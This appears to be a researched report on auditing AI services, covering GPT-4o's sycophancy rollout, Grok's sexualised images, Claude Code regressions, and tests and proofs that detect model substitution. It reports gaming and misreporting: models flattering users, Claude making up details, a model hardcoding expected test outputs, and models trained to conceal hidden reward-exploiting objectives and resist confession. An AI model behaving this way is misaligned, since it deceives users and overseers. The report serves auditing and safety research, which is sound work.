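Behavioural evaluation is the obvious way to find a fault that isn't written down anywhere, and OpenAI had done a lot of it. Its standard test sets generally gave good results. In A/B tests, which give some users the new model and others the old one, the small group with the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

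None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. Good results in the A/B tests could not rule out sycophancy either, because the tests relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. If people reward flattery in the training data, they will probably reward it in the test as well.

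OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so reading it wouldn't have revealed that the model was sycophantic either. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model "that so clearly has different goals than they want for it". An auditor with the Model Spec and the system prompt would have known what OpenAI wanted. They could have discovered that the model behaved differently by showing it bad plans and mistaken beliefs and counting how often it approved of them.

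OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems as reasons to delay a release. It also promised to give more weight to the judgement of people who try the model. Their judgement was more accurate than the quantitative results in this case, though OpenAI says some of them were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy.

### Sexualised images from Grok in 2026

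The next large dispute about Grok concerned images, which users could request by replying to a photograph on X. By early January 2026, people were making nearly 6,700 requests an hour for sexually suggestive images or for pictures with clothing removed, according to a risk assessment by Common Sense Media (2026), a US group that reviews technology for families.

The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Two per cent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. These classifications came from Google's Gemini model, so the exact shares depend on its accuracy, particularly for age. The study covered public posts, not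 images generated privately in the Grok app.

That distinction mattered when X said it would block Grok from producing sexualised images in public posts, with further limits in places where such content is illegal. Nine reporters then tested the separate Grok chatbot for Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked Grok to put the people in sexual or humiliating poses. They often told Grok that the person had not consented or was especially vulnerable.

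| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images produced | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that in 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. When the reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, all three declined every time.

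This is strong evidence that the chatbot would often make such images after the new restrictions. It is much less clear whether xAI improved the chatbot between the two rounds. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten, and the company did not say whether it had altered anything.

The reporters also couldn't use the tests to locate the rule that produced a refusal. In 24 of the 98 attempts, they got no sexualised image of the person, but Grok described a request as inappropriate only seven times. Some other attempts produced no response, a general error message or a picture of somebody else. The model might have followed an instruction in its prompt, a filter might have blocked the result, or the image generator might have failed.

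Reading the prompt would not have settled this either. An auditor who found a sentence forbidding sexualised images of people without their consent would have learned what xAI wanted. But the reporters' requests stated that the subjects had not consented, and Grok still produced the images. If the prompt contained such a sentence, Grok didn't follow it reliably. A filter that checks finished images could block such images without any instruction in the prompt.

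The names of Grok's safety settings did not reliably indicate how it would behave. Parents could see that "Kids Mode" was on but not what it prevented, and Common Sense Media found that Grok still produced sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas in that mode.

In January, Ofcom gave X until the 9th to explain how it was protecting users, then opened an investigation. It used its formal powers to collect evidence that reporters could not get. In an October 2026 update, Ofcom said it had examined X's assessment of the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report such content, and X's decisions about those reports. These are duties of the platform, so the wording of Grok's prompts may have little effect on the result.

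The investigation also found a problem outside the original complaint, which was that accounts X had not verified as belonging to adults could in some circumstances still see age-restricted pornography. X changed its service in response. By then xAI had become SpaceXAI, and it had stopped UK users of the separate Grok app from generating, viewing or sharing pornography, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. As of 14 October, Ofcom had not yet decided whether X had broken the law.

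### What published prompts leave out

Of the major AI companies the Verge checked in May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the few that published their system prompts, according to its report *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. OpenAI did not, so outsiders had to extract ChatGPT's prompt before they could compare versions. xAI's repository includes the prompts for the Grok assistant and the bot on X, but not those for labelling and spam.

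Extracting a system prompt from a model is a poor substitute for having the company publish it. In July 2025, a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, which cost $300 a month, for its system prompt, and it refused. The user asked whether its instructions required this, and it answered yes. Willison first took this as a sign that xAI was hiding the prompt, then added two other possibilities. The site may have failed to display text containing certain formatting tags, or the model may have searched the web and found the prompt for ordinary Grok 4. He concluded that outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right.

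A published prompt is more reliable as a record of what a company chose to tell its model. Outsiders noticed xAI's line on political incorrectness within days, and the public debated it knowing its actual wording and date. Publication also lets people test an instruction, as the New York Times did, without the company's permission.

To explain a particular answer, however, an auditor needs to know which version of the model produced it and the whole input the model received: the prompt with its switches resolved, anything other code attached, and the conversation or thread. With this record from 8 July, outsiders could have seen the old instructions alongside the published ones. They could then have repeated xAI's ablations and counted the results, if they could run the same model. For a private chatbot, the record would contain users' conversations, so a company could show it to a regulator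 but could not simply publish it.

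## Detecting unannounced changes in language-model services

A company that rents a language model usually knows the model's name and price but not how the provider runs it. The provider can change the system prompt, as xAI did with Grok, and several other settings without changing the name. It can store each model weight with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. Going from 16 bits per weight to 8 shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to 70, so it needs fewer chips, but its answers change slightly. The provider can also lower the reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model writes before it answers, or send some requests to a cheaper model.

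Some changes are accidents. Willison quotes a notice in which Anthropic said that an update to its serving software had worsened some answers from its model Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours in August 2025. During that time, customers still requested, and apparently received, a model with the same name.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which reads and edits a user's files. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published in April, traces the complaints to three changes.

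| Change | In effect | Anthropic's reason | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Long waits that made the program seem frozen | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Meant to make idle sessions cheaper and faster to resume | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Opus 4.7 wrote too much | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

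Anthropic did announce the first change, which made medium effort the default, in a dialog box inside Claude Code. In its tests, medium effort had shown slightly less intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic later added notices and a more visible selector, but most users stayed on medium. One user on the forum Hacker News said he learned of the new default only after the quality of the output collapsed, and that he lost about a day's work as a result.

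The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new message, so the model can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but the program kept deleting it on every turn for the rest of the session and left only the latest block. Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped the service from reusing stored text, and Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

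The third change was an instruction to the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) mentions a user who said the instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. Outsiders can't easily check whether the user was right, for the same reason they can't confirm that X is running its published code.

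### What users measured first

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip maker AMD, in early April. According to InfoQ, her report covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as opening or editing a file. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that the average number of times Claude read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to two. Her team also ran a script to catch Claude stopping early or asking for unnecessary permission. It found no cases before 8 March and about 10 a day from then until the end of the month.

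Those counts are fairly good evidence of a change in one team's work, because they record actions rather than impressions. Laurenzo's explanation for the decline is weaker. According to TechRadar, Laurenzo linked it to an update that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Cherny answered that the update changed only the display, and that the saved logs would lack the reasoning even though the model had done it. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* notes that Claude had generated the report.

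InfoQ writes that the reported symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, but the dates match less well. The deletion bug began on 26 March and the length limits in April, so neither can explain a decline in early March. The lower default effort setting can, but a commenter who claimed to have written the report said the problem persisted at maximum effort. If that was true throughout, there was also another cause.

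Another possible cause was adaptive thinking, a feature that let the model set how long it reasoned. After reading five transcripts from another user, bcherny confirmed that every request had carried the setting "effort=high", yet Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up details such as a version number. Adaptive thinking had apparently allocated no reasoning to those turns. An auditor who checked the effort setting in those sessions would have found it correct.

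Other measurements were wrong. On 12 April, the company BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 per cent on its test for made-up answers (Cryptonomist, 2026). Critics replied that the two runs had used different sets of tasks, and that the score had barely changed on the tasks common to both (Okoth, 2026, *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'*). According to Anthropic's dates, none of its three changes was in effect on 12 April.

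### Why Anthropic's tests were slow to show it

Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked routine at first. Fortune (2026) reported that some users said they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's early responses. The deletion bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It later ran its own review tool on the faulty code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

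The length limits passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3 per cent drop on one test only after it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests.

A drop of that size is hard to detect. The outside tracker MarginLab runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a secondary source, a change in the success rate must reach about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant with 50 tasks, 4.8 points with 350 and 2.3 points with 1,400. The length limits lasted four days, or some 200 tasks, which is enough to detect only a change of at least six or seven points. If Anthropic's 3 per cent means percentage points, the tracker would have needed roughly 800 tasks to have a 50 per cent chance of detecting the drop.

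Anthropic now promises broad tests for every change to the prompt, gradual releases, and more staff on the version that customers use.

### Comparing a service with a reference copy

An auditor can use a two-sample test to check whether a service's answers come from the same source as those from a trusted copy of the model. The auditor sends the same prompts to both, collects many answers from each, and checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would produce. One answer from each isn't enough, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Benchmarks measure whether answers are right, but this test only compares them, so it also works on tasks with no right answer.

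Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced this approach for language-model services. They measure the difference with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel *k*, a function that gives similar answers a high number and dissimilar ones a low number:

MMD = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are two answers from the reference copy, *y* and *y*′ are two answers from the service, and E is the average over many such pairs. Some authors call this quantity the squared MMD. If answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do, the terms cancel and the distance is zero.

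Suppose the auditor asks for "heads" or "tails", and the kernel *k* is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The reference copy answers "heads" 70 per cent of the time, and the service 50 per cent. The probability of a match is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 for two reference answers, 0.50 for two service answers, and 0.50 for one answer from each. The distance is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. *AgentProv* (2026) uses a kernel of this kind to compare which tools an agent picks.

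To test whether the distance of 0.08 could be due to chance, the auditor pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two equal groups and measures the distance again. The *p*-value is the share of these random splits that give a distance at least as large as the original. The next table assumes that the observed shares are exactly 70 and 50 per cent, and estimates the distance from them.

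| Answers from each source | "Heads", reference | "Heads", service | Distance | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 0.08 | 65% |
| 50 | 35 | 25 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 100 | 70 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.6% |

With 10 answers each, random piles usually differ by as much as the real ones. With 100, they hardly ever do.

This kernel is of little use for longer text because two paragraphs almost never match exactly. Gao and colleagues therefore count the positions at which two answers have the same token. If we treat each word as a token, "The fee is five pounds" and "The fee was five pounds" match at four positions. "The monthly fee is five pounds" matches the first sentence at only one, because the extra word shifts the rest.

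The method can also miss differences between models. If one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" equally often, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" equally often, both use each word equally often at each position. The distance between them is therefore zero, even though they never give the same answer.

### Results from commercial services

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. They used 25 prompts from Wikipedia and drew an average of 10 answers to each, up to 50 tokens long. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test detected a typical case of quantisation or watermarking (hiding a statistical signature in the text) 77.4 per cent of the time. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

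The researchers then tested 31 services from nine companies, all offering versions of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights, so they could run reference copies. They counted a service as different only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit copy, and 11 of the 31 did. All four of Perplexity's services differed, as did three of Amazon Bedrock's four. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per service, fewer than one false alarm would be expected among the 31. Each test cost under a dollar.

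One of Perplexity's services differed from the genuine Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The service's answers varied less than the reference copy's, but a different sampling setting could also cause this, so the result doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, and says no provider saw the results before publication.

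Later work has made a failed test harder to interpret. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared providers that claimed to offer the same model and found differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantisation and low-level software. Differences this common are poor evidence of deception. But some services do substitute a different model outright. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8 per cent of services failed an identity check, including one sold as GPT-5 that resembled GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model.

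If a test finds no difference between two models, they may still differ, because the auditor may have collected too few answers. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops tests for showing that two distributions are close. The auditor chooses how large a distance to tolerate and concludes that the service is close enough only if the data rule out a larger distance.

### Hiding a substitution

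A dishonest provider can send only a share ε of requests to a cheaper model. This multiplies the difference between the two distributions by ε and the MMD, as defined above, by ε², so diverting a fifth of requests leaves only 4 per cent of the original MMD. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this with a quantised Llama model. At 20 per cent substitution, the test flagged a change no more often than it would for an honest provider.

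Cai and colleagues also found that classifiers trained to recognise a model's style did no better than chance at separating quantised models from the originals. Asking a model for its name doesn't help, since quantisation leaves the name unchanged and a system prompt can supply a false one. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The probabilities a model assigns to its words are stronger evidence, but in March 2025 Anthropic didn't offer them and OpenAI offered only the top 20 for each word.

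Newer methods extract more information from the text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries one such method on quantised, fine-tuned and replaced models. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the method compares each answer from the service with about 100 from a local copy of the model and ranks it among them by probability. If the service and the local copy use the same model, every rank is equally likely. The auditor needs the probabilities only from the local copy.

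Zhang and colleagues ask the service for random digits or coin tosses, because models have different habits when they try to be random. They use the share of unusual answers to estimate how much traffic the provider has diverted to a substitute model. Suppose 2 per cent of answers from the genuine model look unusual, compared with 40 per cent from the substitute. If 13.4 per cent of the service's answers look unusual, the diverted share is (0.134 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02), or 30 per cent. In their tests on commercial models, they detected diversion at that level 85 per cent of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7 per cent of cases. These figures cover only pairs of models that they could already tell apart well enough.

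They leave out changes to reasoning effort, on the grounds that a reseller that bills by the token gains nothing from them. That argument doesn't apply to flat-rate subscriptions, where less reasoning saves the provider money. Anthropic has denied that a shortage of computing power caused it to lower its default reasoning effort, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

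### From a difference to its cause

Two-sample tests would probably have worked poorly on Claude Code. Nobody outside Anthropic has a reference copy of Claude, so an outsider could only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. A comparison through Anthropic's API would correctly have found no change, because the faults were in the product built around the model. A test of Claude Code itself that used short, fresh sessions would have missed the deletion bug. The version number rose from 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 between 10 and 20 April, so an auditor who compared one week with the next would also have detected many harmless updates.

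Even a clear result doesn't identify what changed. Quantised weights, a new prompt or lower effort could each produce a distance of 0.08. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to make a reference copy with each change and see which copy the service most resembled, which is possible for Llama but not for Claude.

The distance is also a poor guide to whether a change matters. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the MMD and differences in accuracy on programming tasks (R² = 0.39), and the link could be weaker for safety. If the imaginary bank's chatbot began every answer with "Hi" instead of "Hello", the test would easily detect the change, even though it was harmless. If the chatbot revealed another customer's balance in one answer out of 10,000, ε² would be one in 100 million and the test would almost certainly miss it. An auditor looking for such leaks would do better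 to try to provoke them.

### Proving which model ran

Instead of looking for evidence of a change, customers could ask the provider to prove that there hasn't been one. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, describe how to do this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. The provider proves that it knows a secret *w* for which

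*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

where *x* is the input, *y* the output and *C* the whole computation, written as additions and multiplications. For a language model, *w* would be the model weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fits only those weights, and then attaches a proof to its answer. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights.

Settings can also go into *w*. The bank could then prove that it blocked a payment under the same secret threshold it applied to every other customer, without revealing that the threshold was 80.

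Such proofs require a lot of computation. In 2024, Gao and colleagues considered them impractical for large language models, citing an earlier system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Researchers have since built proof systems for language models, but Scaramuzza and colleagues still recommend full proofs for audits on request rather than for every answer.

Proving only a random sample of answers reduces the computation needed. Suppose a provider diverts a fifth of its requests, and an auditor demands proofs for 1 per cent, chosen after the provider has answered. Each request then has a 0.2 per cent chance of exposing the provider. The provider would have about a 13 per cent chance of escaping detection after 1,000 requests, and a 1 per cent chance after 2,300. Another option splits the computation among several parties that must not collude. Scaramuzza and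 colleagues cite a time of 22.1 seconds for one such system on Llama-2-7B, a small model.

Trusted hardware is much faster. The model runs in a sealed part of the chip, which signs a statement identifying the code and weights it has loaded. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for a small Llama model on a single Nvidia H100. With 64 requests at once, throughput fell by less than 3 per cent, and the wait for the first token rose by 16 per cent. Customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and the provider would have to agree to take part.

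Either kind of proof covers only what the provider commits to. If Anthropic had committed to Claude Code's prompt and default effort, outsiders could have seen that something changed on 4 March and 16 April, even without seeing the new values. The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning would have been harder to detect. A proof about the model alone would have confirmed that the right weights processed each request, even though the requests were missing that reasoning. If the commitment had also covered the program that assembled the requests, the proof would have confirmed only that the faulty code was running as published.

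## What access to a language model's weights adds to an audit

A provider can prove which weights it used without knowing how training has shaped the model's behaviour. An auditor with a copy of the weights can look for behaviour that nobody wrote down, such as the flattery that training produced in GPT-4o. Researchers have tested how much this access helps by planting behaviours in language models and asking auditors to find them.

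### Why nobody can read the weights directly

Llama 3.3 70B, the Meta model used in several of these experiments, has about 70 billion weights. At 5,000 numbers to a page, they would fill 14 million pages, and an auditor who read them all would learn very little. The effect of the bank's threshold of 80 can be described in one sentence, because the code compares it with a single score. But a model weight multiplies one intermediate number, and the model adds the result to thousands of others. The same weight helps produce answers about both recipes and contracts, and its effect depends on all the other weights.

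One way around this is model diffing, which means comparing a new model with the one it was made from to find out what changed. Companies often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, called the base model, on a smaller set of examples than it was first trained on. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a method that subtracts the base model's weights from the new model's, layer by layer, and looks for the strongest patterns in the difference. Other methods compare activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes a text.

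An auditor can also train a probe, a small model that predicts something from the activations of a larger one. To build a lie detector, the auditor collects replies labelled as honest or dishonest, records the activations for each, and trains the probe to tell them apart. The simplest probes multiply each activation by a coefficient and add up the results, much like the French benefits formula. An auditor has to know what to look for before training a probe. Model diffing can be done without knowing this, but the auditor needs the base model.

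### One comparison, step by step

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare activations in five steps:

1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, and record the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the difference over all the samples.
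3. Insert this average difference into a short prompt that makes the model turn it into words, and list the most likely tokens.
4. Add a magnified copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests. This is called steering, and here it exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning added.
5. Give the results to an investigator, in this case another language model, which forms a theory and can test it by questioning both models.

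Suppose a layer had only three activations. On the opening words of web pages, they average 0.2, 1.0 and −0.5 in the base model, and 0.2, 1.0 and 0.4 in the fine-tuned model. The difference is 0, 0 and 0.9. The pages have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model adds the 0.9 to text on any subject.

One of the models that Minder and colleagues studied had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, so an auditor who read its training data would have found no mention of cats. The third step produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In the fourth step, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced the phrase "a cozy cat coffee".

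They tried the method on 33 fine-tuned models. The investigator, with five questions and the results of steps 3 and 4, identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. An investigator with 50 questions but no activations did so for 39 per cent. Details were harder to recover. The first investigator scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30 per cent of the models, and the second for 1 per cent.

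### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

Minder and colleagues themselves doubt that models like these are realistic. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by treating all text as slightly about baking, and this tendency is probably the trace the method finds. Adding unrelated text equal to a tenth of the original training data made the traces much weaker. When there was as much unrelated text as original data, no investigator scored above 2 on average.

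General chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic was probably more like this training than like training about cakes, so the method might well have missed it.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) planted the same three quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion, using seven training methods. How well interpretability tools detected a quirk depended strongly on the training method.

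Artificial training can also make the tools look worse than they are. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares two models that showed the same planted behaviour 71 per cent of the time. One was so damaged that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation, and a tool for reading activations found fewer relevant words in that model than in the other. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) therefore says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with ones that arise naturally.

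### The auditing game of 2025

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with human auditors, a game in which one group trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and other teams tried to find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, summarises the experiment.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers taught the model 52 false claims about what reward models prefer. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. The model learned to exploit these supposed preferences, and further training taught it to hide that it was doing so.

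*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The teams' methods included testing the model's behaviour, examining its internals and searching its training data. Goyal and colleagues say that teams succeeded because they had access to the weights and the training data, and that the team limited to an API failed. According to Google DeepMind's summary, success relied heavily on samples of the training data.

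The game is weak evidence about the value of access to weights, because the unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the training data, and apparently no team had one without the other. Training data counts as outside-the-box access, so the result may mainly show the value of a company's records. Separating their effects would have required one team with only the data and another with only the weights.

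Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the API team would have been the one to fail one time in four. Its failure shows that capable people can miss a hidden objective when they test a model from outside, but not that outside testing can't succeed, or how often it fails. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) acknowledges the same limit. Its game had a single team of auditors, who could not repeat the exercise once they knew the answers, so the researchers could not estimate a detection rate.

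Researchers later rebuilt the game's model on Llama 3.3 70B, and two studies examined this copy without relying on its training data. Kocher and colleagues compared the base and fine-tuned models' logits, the raw scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The train leaves at", and the base model gives "chocolate" a score of −3 while the fine-tuned model gives it −1. Neither model would write "chocolate" there, so an auditor reading their answers would miss the difference. Kocher and colleagues suggest recording the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of 30 positions in 1,000 texts, then counting which tokens were recorded most often.

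The resulting list contained words related to at least a third of the 52 claims, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know the subject, but not whether the model favoured something in Kotlin code or avoided it. Rotterdam's ranking of variables has the same limit. Kocher and colleagues also already knew the claims when they matched the words to them. Their method doesn't need activations or weights, but it needs both models' scores for every token, which is more than OpenAI or Anthropic offered customers in 2025.

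In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the weights instead of just reading them. They fine-tuned several hundred models to have known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that makes each model describe its own behaviour. With the add-on attached, the rebuilt model reported 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without it. It never stated the underlying objective, which was to get high scores from reward models.

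### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a language model so they could repeat an audit many times. Their benchmark contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

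The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model, wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

Three of the tools changed how the investigator could prompt the model. With prefilling, the investigator chose the first words of the model's reply. With text completion, it removed the chat format and had the model continue a piece of text. With user sampling, it had the model write the user's next message.

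| Added to ordinary chat | Uses internals | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or user sampling, with the investigator's own prompts | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with many prompts by a second model | No | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with many prompts by a second model | No | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with many prompts by a second model | No | 58.0% |
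| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Five tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tools made little difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

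An extra tool can harm an audit by suggesting false leads. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent time on those. The investigator also failed to use some good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test results. A tool that breaks activations into labelled features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code.

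The best text-based tools require control over the whole text that reaches the model, including the markers for each speaker, which a normal chat window doesn't provide. The second model was also crucial, because without it the same three techniques were no better than chat. The success of these tools therefore doesn't show that ordinary testing is enough. *Pando* (2026) recommends comparing each internal method with an external one that has an equal budget and the same answers to work from.

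Chat alone reliably found behaviours that appeared in ordinary answers, such as flattery. It rarely found the model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no tool that used internals helped. User sampling with a second model exposed that behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another, because the model wrote messages as users who said they worked at Anthropic. Nearly every method failed on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

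Later results suggest that the first internal tools were not very good. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that better honesty steering succeeded about 83 to 91 per cent of the time on the models trained on documents, compared with 35 to 39 per cent for the original steering tool. Text completion with a second model did about as well, reaching 83 to 87 per cent on the same kinds of model. There is still no such comparison for models trained on conversations, where tools are most needed.

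Shenoy and colleagues' add-on reached 59 per cent over the whole benchmark. They put the next-best method at 53 per cent, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 per cent for text completion, so the lead may be only one percentage point. A wider review of research on model internals, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), found that current tools, such as models trained to describe activations in words, gave investigating agents no clear gains.

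Some failures may also come from the test models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from the benchmark's smaller, 14-billion-weight series, and only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour when given suitable prompts.

### Trading access for data and computing power

AuditBench varies the tools but doesn't measure whether more queries could make up for less access. Goyal and colleagues varied three resources together: how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and the size of the auditor's probe, which represented computing power. They trained probes 64 times for each combination and looked for combinations that gave equally good audits.

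The study covered three tasks. The first was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The second was to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The third was to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. For the last two tasks, the table gives the area under the curve, the same measure used for the sepsis model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

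| | Fairness gap | Swapped responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models |
| Queries allowed | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | From 100 to 3,000 transcripts for each language model |
| More access | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Area rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | First visible hidden layer adds 0.13, each further layer 0.01 or less |
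| More queries | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Helps up to about 100 | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
| Larger probe | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 | Rarely helps | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

Access to the weights helped only marginally with the fairness gap because the gap is a property of the outputs. If a classifier gives a positive output for about half the people in each group, an auditor who queries 50 from each and subtracts the averages will typically be wrong by about 8 percentage points. More queries reduce that error. Behavioural evaluation was therefore enough to measure the gap, provided the auditor could make enough queries and the outputs were genuine.

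In the second task, the auditor could no longer be sure that the answers were genuine. It is as if the imaginary bank, when asked to score a suspicious payment, reported the score of a similar but innocent one. Goyal and colleagues chose replacement inputs that were hard to notice. When the auditor saw only the prediction, the area stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. The raw score added 0.08 and the last hidden layer 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, plausibly because it keeps more information about the input the model actually processed.

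An average of about 0.69 is still far from reliable detection. The developer in this experiment also passed on the real activations for the replacement input, but a more determined developer might try to forge them. An auditor with a copy of the weights could skip the probe, run the original input and compare the answers. The auditor would still be unsure whether the copy was the model that customers used.

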